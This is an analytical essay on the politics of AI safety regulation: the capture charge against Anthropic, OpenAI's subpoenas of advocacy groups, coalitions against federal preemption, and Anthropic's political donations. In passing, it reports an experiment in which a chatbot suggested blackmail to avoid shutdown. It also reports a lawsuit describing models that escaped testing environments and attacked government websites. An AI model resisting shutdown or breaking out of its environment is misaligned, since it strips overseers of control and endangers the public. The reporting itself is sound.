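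Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI, whereas Liron Shapira and Rob Miles, two critics within AI safety, objected that the company was helping to create that danger. Albergotti discussed Sacks's accusation alongside a recent debate between the two, though neither was replying to Sacks. Shapira thought Anthropic's mission hypocritical. Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wanted Anthropic to tell governments that it was well placed to handle the safety problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. A safety group that kept its distance from Anthropic in these weeks could have been responding to that older disagreement rather than to the White House.

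### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode was already answering questions about whether it had a secret backer when Sacks posted. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), published the same day as his post, reported that OpenAI had served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to the group and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

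The subpoenas came from OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, which would loosen its non-profit parent's control. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an argument submitted to the court by an outsider, supporting some of Musk's points. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was legitimate to ask who was funding Encode because he found it surprising that a safety group would side with Musk.

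Kwon published the nine requests to Encode to show that they were about Musk. The list, which thezvi transcribed, only partly supports him. Most of the requests mention Musk or his attempt to buy OpenAI, but one was for the identity of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates. Another, made while legislators were still debating SB 53, was for all documents and communications about the bill or its potential effect on OpenAI. Kwon replied that "all" is standard in such requests, and that lawyers on each side then negotiate to narrow them.

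Michael Page, a former litigator who had once worked at OpenAI, disputed that any of this was routine. He wrote that non-profits often file amicus briefs but that parties to a lawsuit very rarely subpoena them for it, and that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter against the restructuring. But he also pointed out that OpenAI had subpoenaed The Midas Project, LASST and Eko, none of which had filed a brief in Musk's case, and anyone can check this against court records. All three had campaigned against the restructuring, as Encode had.

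Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, joked that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him. According to Goldman, Johnston said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner organisation his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon replied that The Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to OpenAI's plans, and that this raised the same question about funding.

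It is harder to establish that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired lawyers who use such tactics all the time and had failed to supervise them. Kwon said that the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery. Regardless of intent, OpenAI asked for far more than it needed to find out whether Musk was paying its critics. Some of its own staff were uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

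### How Encode replied

Encode refused to hand over any documents. It said that Musk did not fund it and that OpenAI had no right to its private communications. Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the full story on 10 October. He told Goldman that he had not wanted the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting.

In his thread, Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He also wrote that he had laughed out loud when Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, claimed that it had worked to improve SB 53. He cited a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from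 much of the law. Kwon said OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards.

Calvin criticised only what OpenAI had done. He said that he used its products, that some of its safety research was "worthy of genuine praise" and that many of its employees wanted the company to do good. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, explained this restraint in May 2026. She said Encode would keep meeting OpenAI's lobbyists in every state, so good-faith criticism would be healthier for that long relationship. The dispute brought Encode more attention than it had ever had, so any change in the group's public standing in October 2025 is at least as likely to have come from OpenAI's subpoenas as from Sacks's post.

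### Why the responses are hard to read

Calvin's denial concerned Musk and is not evidence either way about Anthropic. The nine requests name Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, but not Anthropic. Kwon asked more broadly whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI, which would fit Anthropic, but Calvin answered the narrower question about Musk. He was writing four days before Sacks's post, so he had no particular reason to mention Anthropic.

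Encode's quarrel with OpenAI doesn't prove that Encode is independent of Anthropic, because Anthropic benefits from criticism of its main competitor. The Decoder reports that Encode helped draft SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. That weakens Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state bills, at least in the case of SB 53.

OpenAI's suspicion that Musk was secretly directing California's AI safety campaigners had some basis in his public record. He had endorsed one of their bills, SB 1047, in 2024, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a list of AI companies' policy positions. But by late October 2025 he was siding with the official who blamed Anthropic for such bills.

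It is also hard to tell whether legislators were responding to Sacks. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed the significance of SB 53 and what Wiener had learned from the fight over SB 1047 in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* published a week after Sacks's post. Wiener was clearly still promoting his law, but it was newly signed and he would probably have given the interview to explain it even if Sacks had not posted.

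A group or legislator could respond to the capture charge in five ways: defend Anthropic, defend the bill but not the company, deny acting for the company, criticise it, or say nothing about it. The table sorts the statements as far as the evidence allows.

| Who | Date in 2025 | Statement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Ó hÉigeartaigh and thezvi | Week of 14 October | Clark meant what he wrote | Defended Anthropic |
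| Wiener | 21 October | Explained the significance of SB 53 | Defended the bill; view of the charge unclear |
| Encode | 10 October | Defended SB 53 and denied any tie to Musk | Defended the bill, before Sacks's post |
| The Midas Project | 10 October | Denied that Musk funded it | Unclear; the denial concerned Musk, before Sacks's post |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Mid-October | Criticised OpenAI for the subpoenas | Unclear |
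| Shapira and Miles | By 17 October | Objected to Anthropic's building advanced AI | Criticised Anthropic, but not in reply to Sacks |

No one in the table denied acting for Anthropic, and the table does not list anyone as having stayed silent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute, Alex Bores and most members of Congress are missing from it, but they may have answered Sacks in posts or interviews that it does not include.

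Even confirmed silence would be hard to interpret. Praising Anthropic would have given Krishnan another reason to treat the company and the safety lobby as a single camp, while denying that they worked for Anthropic would have spread the accusation to people who had never heard it. A group might have kept quiet to avoid these problems, or because it was busy or had no view. Encode's handling of the subpoenas shows how easily silence can be misread. The group withheld the most damaging details for two months because it had a bill to pass, and an outsider could have concluded that it had little to complain about.

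### Leicht's advice to Anthropic

In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht accepted that Anthropic was sincere but worried that it had taken on several public roles that undermined one another. He was writing after the company reported in November that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for cyber espionage. Critics had seen an agenda behind that report, as they had behind Clark's remarks in October and the company's support for SB 53. Leicht thought that well-meaning people had made each of these decisions on its merits. He pointed out that a company that really believes AI is dangerous will expect more information to help its case, so it doesn't need to spread fear.

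Anthropic mattered most to the coalitions as a policy advocate. Its positions usually fall between those of the safety groups and the rest of the industry. Leicht wrote that legislators and their staff therefore use its position to judge how extreme a bill is, and assume that a bill Anthropic can accept cannot be too harmful to business. A small non-profit cannot provide this industry cover itself. For example, a supporter of SB 53 could show Anthropic's September endorsement to a colleague who had heard that AI companies could not accept the bill.

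Anthropic had given safety advocates less political support in 2024. Leicht calls it the only major company that did not reject SB 1047 outright, but this overlooks Musk's endorsement of the bill. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* records that Anthropic's position was first "support if amended", then neutral on the final bill.

Anthropic's endorsement could help a bill in Sacramento but hurt a similar one in Washington, because an industry endorsement carries less weight with Republicans who regard the company as an ally of the Democrats. Leicht wrote that Anthropic's support for SB 53 had tied it to Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, and had repeatedly drawn it into unproductive arguments on social media. Anthropic had also hired prominent former Biden officials. Leicht noted that other labs had too, but Anthropic was under closer scrutiny and people in Washington noticed. Axios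 pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president. According to Nolan, he had also once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

Leicht was even more concerned about Anthropic's role as a neutral source of information. Many safety advocates expect governments to act only after a warning shot, a small disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger. Somebody has to recognise the event and show that AI caused it, which is difficult with a cyberattack or biological attack. A frontier developer can see how people use its models, and people should believe its warnings because it normally has a commercial reason not to raise false alarms. But if the developer also campaigns for regulation, opponents will discount its warnings. It then has a reason to publish even more alarming ones to compensate, which makes opponents trust it less.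 Leicht stressed that this can happen even if Anthropic never exaggerates.

Leicht tentatively recommended that Anthropic move back towards neutrality by campaigning less for particular laws and distancing itself less visibly from the Trump administration. He expected that Anthropic might give to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safety. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) He predicted that the politics would get uglier once opponents could portray Anthropic as paying for the campaign to slow AI down, so he advised making sure that no such fund depended too heavily on one lab. He also suggested following the example of OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whose involvement in super PACs left the company with some plausible deniability.

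Deniability might protect Anthropic, but it would hurt the safety groups. In October, critics accused the groups of having hidden backers, and Calvin and Johnston could answer simply because they had no money from Musk to explain. If Anthropic's leaders had quietly paid for a campaign, the groups that benefited could not have answered as simply about Anthropic. If the company donated in its own name, the groups could at least say what they had received and refused. Leicht's other suggestion, to spread the funding among more donors, would help both the company and the groups.

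If the coalitions followed Leicht's advice, they would also lose their most useful corporate supporter, though he doubted that this would hurt them much. He expected AI laws to pass increasingly as victories for one side, with less need for a company in the middle to endorse a compromise. Anthropic's attempt at a compromise on SB 1047 had failed, and he suspected that SB 53 would have passed without its help. If he was right about SB 53, Sacks had greatly overstated Anthropic's importance to the state bills. But nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a bill that no major AI company supported.

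Leicht admitted that a pivot would bring Anthropic little benefit over the next few years, because its opponents wouldn't believe it. This is awkward for his argument, since Anthropic expects AI to transform the world within a few years. A company with that view might reasonably use its influence to shape laws now and accept that some people will distrust its research. Leicht saw the appeal of this but disagreed, because he thought other organisations could campaign for laws while very few could report with authority on what the most advanced models were doing.

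thezvi had already made a milder version of the same criticism in October. He thought Anthropic had sometimes annoyed the White House without getting better policy in return, and had at other times given up good policy without gaining much goodwill. Unlike Leicht, he concluded that the company should do both jobs more skilfully, not that it should give one of them up.

The safety groups had also made enemies on their own. In a separate essay, *The Devil You Know*, Leicht asked why Sacks kept attacking safety advocates when other critics of AI were much more hostile to technology. He attributed this partly to an obscure feud within Silicon Valley and partly to the advocates' own mistakes, including hasty political alliances. If he is right, the groups would have faced less hostility had Anthropic been more neutral, but they would still have faced some.

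In *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim disagreed with Leicht on the related question of how much safety advocates should concede to get a federal law. He agreed that it was worth trying to pass something soon, but he thought advocates were in a strong position because voters were worried about AI and wanted regulation. He therefore thought they should give up only a narrow set of state powers in return for federal rules on frontier safety. He warned that a broader deal would alienate their coalition partners. If public opinion gives the campaigners that much strength, losing Anthropic's endorsement would hurt them less than losing those partners.

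## Did the campaigns change their message or their allies?

Months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, campaigners had built a broad, cross-party coalition to stop federal preemption of state AI laws. They kept most of the coalition's arguments after his post, and preemption returned to Congress about a month later. During 2026, some campaigns shifted their message towards jobs and others towards catastrophe. Polling, elections and events in AI explain these shifts better than Sacks's accusation does.

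### The coalition of summer 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to a tax and spending bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states had objected to the ban in a letter to Congress, warning that it would stop them dealing with deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job displacement, StateScoop reported. MacKenzie's release for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, also lists protections for artists among the laws at risk. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Republicans thus made up half of the group, although Sacks would later describe state AI regulation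 as something the left was pushing through blue states.

Encode worked mainly with children's groups. Late that month it joined Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance in leading more than 140 organisations against the ban. In their letter, which Encode AI (2025) quoted in a press release, they argued that AI companies would get "exactly what they want: no rules, no accountability, and total control". That was unfair to Anthropic, which had publicly opposed the ban. The campaigners were already treating AI companies as a single opponent, so a later letter that leaves Anthropic out isn't good evidence that they had distanced themselves from it.

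The label "Big Tech" is just as old. On 3 June Public Citizen called the moratorium a "thinly veiled gift to Big Tech", according to MLex's *State lawmakers urge US Congress to reject AI preemption* (2025). Two weeks later Common Sense Media blamed "giant tech companies that want a free pass" in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025).

The Alliance for Secure AI was already adjusting its message to its audience. *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025), QOSHE's repost of an article from The Hill, reports that the group began a six-figure advertising campaign in the Washington area on 30 June, with two spots aimed at different political audiences. The campaign opens with a podcast clip in which Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter of the moratorium, asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity".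 *Shifting the Narrative*, a flattering International Business Times profile from before the charge, quotes the group's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, as saying that it talked to "left, right, center, everyone".

Some of the alliances were even older, formed more than a year before Sacks's post. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, told 80,000 Hours that her group had recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors in 2024 to support SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

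### Preemption returns

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Sponsors often attach measures that might fail alone to this defence bill because Congress passes it every year. President Trump backed the idea on 18 November, calling for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). A draft executive order was also circulating that would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

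More than 250 organisations replied the next day in a letter published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI signed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Greenpeace USA, and groups representing workers at Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Few signatories were recognisably conservative, and some, such as the Southern Poverty Law Center, were unlikely partners for a Republican strategist like Steinhauser.

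The signatories argued mostly from harms that had already happened. They cited chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors, biased decisions in healthcare, and deepfakes of women and girls. Under preemption, they wrote, a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and still escape accountability. They noted that Kentucky, Ohio and North Dakota had also considered AI laws. Only at the end of a sentence that began with rents did they mention cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, the kind of danger SB 53 addresses.

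Other opponents wrote to Congress separately, each with their own argument:

- Senator Markey's office (2025) told fellow Democrats that "Big Tech" was attacking states' rights and endangering children, workers and the electricity grid.
- Representative Ross's office (2025) warned that the clause would wipe out state protections for women and girls against AI-facilitated harassment.
- The California Attorney General (2025) argued that the state's own economy proved that regulation and innovation could coexist.
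- A group of faith leaders also wrote, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which cited an Institute for Family Studies poll in which Americans opposed the clause three to one.

By writing separate letters, people who would never have appeared together could ask for the same vote without having to agree on why AI was dangerous or whether Anthropic was a good company.

State legislators wrote again a few days after Trump's post. MacKenzie's release, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, lists 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent from 43 states, which adds up to 280 signatories, not the 290 in the headline. The Republican share of signatories had fallen from 50% in June to 37%.

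This is the clearest measurable change in the coalition's allies. It could mean that Sacks had made AI regulation a partisan issue, but the president had just endorsed preemption by name, which gave Republican legislators a much stronger reason not to sign the letter than an argument on X about Anthropic did. The organisers probably also had less time than in June. Even so, 103 Republicans signed, which may be more surprising than the change.

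Congress left the clause out of the defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to make some federal funding depend on states' compliance. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress for full preemption.

### The argument over who benefits

Supporters of preemption made a version of the capture argument that did not depend on Anthropic's motives. In a January 2026 coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity (2026) argued that large firms might be able to absorb the cost of differing state laws but start-ups could not, and asked for temporary preemption to protect the start-ups.

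Opponents of preemption raised the same suspicion about it. The digital rights group EFF wrote that preemption would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". Both sides therefore claimed to be protecting the public from large companies, and the campaigners could answer the general argument about capture without defending or mentioning Anthropic.

Child safety was harder for the White House to argue against. Executive Order 14365 exempted state child-safety laws, and the national framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 included measures to protect children. The Daily Signal (2026), a conservative outlet, reported that many child-safety advocates thought the framework was too weak.

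Some of those advocates were conservatives with their own funding. Three days after the framework came out, conservative groups and supporters of stricter online-safety laws launched the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million that year. In its polling, 83% of voters were concerned about the development of AI and 81% supported government guardrails. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) described Republican infighting over AI as a hurdle for the White House plan. If the capture charge was meant to stop conservatives from supporting AI regulation, it hadn't worked on these groups.

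The safety groups' best argument against preemption was about children, but with the exemption for children, Congress could protect every child-safety law and still override SB 53. This may be why the groups kept asking for more than an exemption. In June 2026, a draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws, and the Alliance for Secure AI called instead for a federal floor that states could exceed. Revanur had said in May that opponents of preemption would not negotiate unless Congress offered something stronger than the existing state laws.

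### How Revanur explains the coalition

Revanur's interview with 80,000 Hours is the fullest account of the coalition by one of its organisers. She describes family-first conservatives who think "we are gambling away the human spirit", mothers who lost children to addictive AI companions, and singers and actors who want to stop voice cloning. Encode works with them alongside safety advocates and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Adam Billen, now one of Encode's executive directors, runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies.

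She credits the preemption fight with holding these people together, because groups unite more easily against "a common enemy" than behind a shared proposal. By May 2026 they were in their third such fight and had learned to trust one another. That trust meant Encode could call a partner who objected to a line in a bill and explain it, and partners were more patient with people they didn't think of as "a sellout".

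The interviewer worried that such a broad alliance would support only what all its members could agree on. Revanur answered that Encode sets limits on what it will support. When a partner asks for help with a child-safety bill, Nathan Calvin, the group's general counsel, checks how the bill would affect free speech. Encode also lets bereaved mothers speak for themselves rather than claiming to represent them. It had moved away from its original network of student volunteers because their enthusiasm rarely changed laws.

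Revanur never names Anthropic in the interview. The interviewer does, when she mentions a political committee "backed by Anthropic" that opposes the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. Revanur responds by discussing Leading the Future and the cryptocurrency lobby, whose methods she thinks the super PAC copied. She says in passing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had made people take AI seriously.

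The most suggestive omission in the interview is in her answer to that question, where she could easily have praised Anthropic or separated Encode from it. She may have wanted to avoid the subject, but the question was about how campaign money affected Encode's plans, and Leading the Future was the group spending more and attacking her allies. She talks about OpenAI at length because the interviewer asks about its subpoenas. She also never mentions Sacks or his accusation, which would be strange if it had forced Encode to rebuild its alliances.

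### Comparing the texts

The table compares four pairs of texts from before and after October 2025. The legislators' letters and the two letters from organisations are the closest matches, because they all opposed the same kind of proposal.

| Text | Names Anthropic? | Opponent | Main stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter led by Encode and children's groups, June 2025 | Not in the passage quoted above | "AI companies" | Loss of state protections |
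| Letter from 250 organisations, November 2025 | No | Companies that escape accountability | Discrimination and children; catastrophe in one clause |
| State legislators, June 2025 | Not in the published summaries | The federal ban | Scams, discrimination, jobs, states' powers |
| State legislators, November 2025 | Not in the published extract | The federal ban | Young people, scams, workers, states' powers |
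| Encode's statement on the moratorium, 2025 | No | None named | Deepfake pornography and fraud |
| Encode's website, 2026 | No, though it names OpenAI | None overall | Bioweapons, children, liberty, loss of control |
| Alliance for Secure AI advertisements, June 2025 | Not in the clip quoted above | None in that clip | Human extinction, in that clip |
| Alliance for Secure AI lawsuit, November 2026 | Yes, as a defendant | Five AI developers | Catastrophe |

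The preemption letters barely changed. During the first fight, Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* objected to unaccountable AI with life-or-death powers, and the November signatories made the same objection about "life-or-death decisions". A coalition trying to escape the charge of fearmongering might have dropped that phrase. The organisations' letter did grow from about 140 signatories to more than 250, and Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) mentioned parents' groups first when describing them.

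Encode's own texts shifted towards catastrophic risks. Its 2025 statement, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, was about deepfake pornography and scams against elderly people. By 2026, a single sentence on Encode's home page covered both harm to children and the risk that AI could enable bioweapons or "entirely escape human control". The later text is more alarming, although the comparison is imperfect because a home page has to cover everything a group does, while the statement was about one clause.

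Revanur's history also makes it unlikely that Encode took up the issues of children and jobs to disguise a concern with catastrophic risk. She founded the group in 2020 to work on harms such as biased algorithms in criminal justice and dismissed the larger risks until ChatGPT came out in her first year of college.

### Jobs, creators and catastrophe in 2026

The Alliance for Secure AI emphasized jobs more from March 2026, when it launched JobLoss.ai. The website counts job losses in which AI was cited as a contributing factor, and its total had passed 127,000 by April, according to the encyclopaedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. Legislators can quote the total, but it does not measure how many jobs AI has destroyed, because employers can cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

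Public opinion research suggests a reason for that choice. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and effects on relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported this finding in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an article about safety groups recruiting online creators.

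But many of the creators' videos were about catastrophe. The British non-profit ControlAI paid for YouTube collaborations with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had together drawn just over 8,000. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as automation at work or the end of the world. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posted mainly about work and jobs, for an audience that might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

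Anthropic supplied some of the material. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. This is better evidence that creators looking for an audience will find frightening details themselves than that Anthropic's research spreads fear, though someone who believed the capture charge could cite it as proof of the latter.

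The super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were still accusing these campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Within AI safety, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that advocates raised the alarm to help the labs, but he saw a risk that many were "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

The Future of Life Institute made the most ambitious attempt to reach both parties. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign that could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). All five states were due to elect a senator that November, so the capture charge isn't needed to explain why the institute chose them. The institute also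 promoted a declaration of AI policy priorities whose supporters ranged from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders. The declaration called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, which people can support without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Republican allies also had their own reasons to prefer arguments about states' rights and children's safety. A state legislator in Kentucky can make those arguments to conservative voters without taking a view on superintelligence. The campaigners had been using both since June 2025, and Trump's support for preemption made them more useful because Republicans who disagreed with him needed to explain their position in Republican terms.

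By the end of 2026, some of the coalition's other members had taken up the safety groups' original fear that AI might threaten humanity. On 12 November, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund cited that threat when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of their most advanced models. In 2025, Public Citizen had opposed the moratorium as a gift to Big Tech.

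The plaintiffs treated the companies' own warnings as admissions, whereas Sacks had dismissed such statements as a tactic for winning regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs pointed to past comments by AI executives, and mentions Dario Amodei's suggestion of a 25% chance that AI development could end in disaster. The suit also describes recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Those incidents gave the groups a new reason to sue, unrelated to the accusation Sacks had made a year earlier.

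## Did Anthropic's donations and shared funders make the groups easier to attack?

Anthropic's donations made the front-group charge easier to believe, but they did not start the attacks. Until February 2026, people who said safety advocates worked for Anthropic had little money to point to. Then the company gave $20 million to a group with its own super PACs. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, had already spent months attacking Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. The gift helped it present him as Anthropic's candidate. Shared funders became more important in September, when David Sacks and others extended the charge to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

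### The gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action, which received Anthropic's $20 million on 12 February, is a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded it. Carson was already at the centre of the coalition when the group he leads received the money. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group has three political committees: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Public First PAC for both.

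In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The company seems to have expected the capture charge, because it added that these policies were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer" and should not hold back smaller firms. That may be a fair defence of the policies, but it does not help a group that accepted $20 million show that it is independent.

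The first advertisements supported two Republicans. Public First Action ran one for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and Defending Our Values ran others for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The Ricketts advertisements were about keeping AI chips away from China. Blackburn's promoted her children's online safety bill and her TRUMP America AI Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The second bill was meant to put into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his executive order against state AI laws, which made it an odd choice for Public First Action to promote, since the group opposed most preemption of state laws.

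Birnbaum's headline reflected a common assumption that Anthropic was paying for election campaigns. That spring Anthropic said it had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. It disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic sold its models to the government, so the ban is a likelier reason for the limit than a wish to protect the group's reputation.

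Anthropic gave the group another $20 million on 21 July. This time Anthropic (2026) stated the limit in the announcement and described it more broadly, saying the group could not use either gift to influence a federal, state or local election. The company was funding public education about AI policy while asking for a much stronger regulator than it had sought in February. It now thought transparency was insufficient and wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models.

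The limit does not fully separate Anthropic from the election spending. If the company pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Tax rules also prevent a non-profit of this type from making election campaigning its primary activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that campaigning must be less than half of its spending. By increasing the group's total spending, Anthropic's gift could therefore raise the amount it may spend on elections. The boundary between education and campaigning is also vague. Transformer describes an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which may count as education because it told viewers to call him rather than vote for him.

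Transformer argues that the confusion over the February gift probably helped Public First Action. Politicians and donors thought a rich company was funding its election spending, so it looked able to compete with Leading the Future. But the confusion also made the group look more dependent on Anthropic than it was, and for about two months neither Anthropic nor the group corrected the impression.

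Carson later said that Public First Action had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. If so, Anthropic's first gift made up 40% of the group's money at that point. By 30 June the group had raised more than $80 million and Anthropic had given nothing further, so its share had fallen to 25% or less. Anthropic's July gift raised its share again, to as much as 40%. Anton Leicht had warned in late 2025 against letting such a fund depend too heavily on one lab, and these figures are close to what he feared.

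### How Leading the Future used the gifts against Bores

Leading the Future began in August 2025, two months before Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. According to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), it started with more than $100 million, and its donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bores became its most prominent target after he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025.

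The super PAC's early advertisements were about Bores's record. One warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report that discloses Anthropic's financial support for NPR. Another called Bores a hypocrite for wanting to abolish the immigration agency ICE after working for Palantir, a data company that had contracts with the agency. *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter saying he had left Palantir because he objected to that work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the super PAC's backers.

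As these reports describe them, neither advertisement mentioned Anthropic. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when Jobs and Democracy put $450,000 into supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). So Leading the Future would have attacked him even without Anthropic's gift.

By May, Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, had told Nguyen that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", as well as by its investors, effective altruists and several "dark money" groups. Vlasto also said that three super PACs were "trying to buy regulatory control of AI for themselves". His remarks combined the capture charge with the front-group charge.

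Each of the three super PACs did have some connection with Anthropic, but the connections were quite different:

- Jobs and Democracy received money from Public First Action, which Anthropic had partly funded on the condition that its own gift stayed out of elections.
- Dream NYC began with a large donation from one Anthropic employee.
- You Can Push Back belonged to Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic.

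An employee or investor can spend money for reasons the company does not share. Larsen said he got involved because of threats from OpenAI's side to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Anthropic employees also gave between $1,000 and $100,000 each to the Republican committee Defending Our Values, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Vlasto was right that people connected to Anthropic paid for much of the support for Bores, but he had not shown that the company directed them or that Bores followed its orders.

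Bores's opponents took up the accusation, calling him a pawn in a corporate battle at debates, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". A campaign with so many outside supporters could also be blamed for what any of them did. Schlossberg had suggested that fake accounts were attacking him on Bores's behalf. Politico found at least eight new accounts posting in favour of Bores, and evidence that pointed to Larsen's super PAC, which declined to comment. Politico also asked Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy whether they were responsible, as Nguyen (2026) describes in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*.

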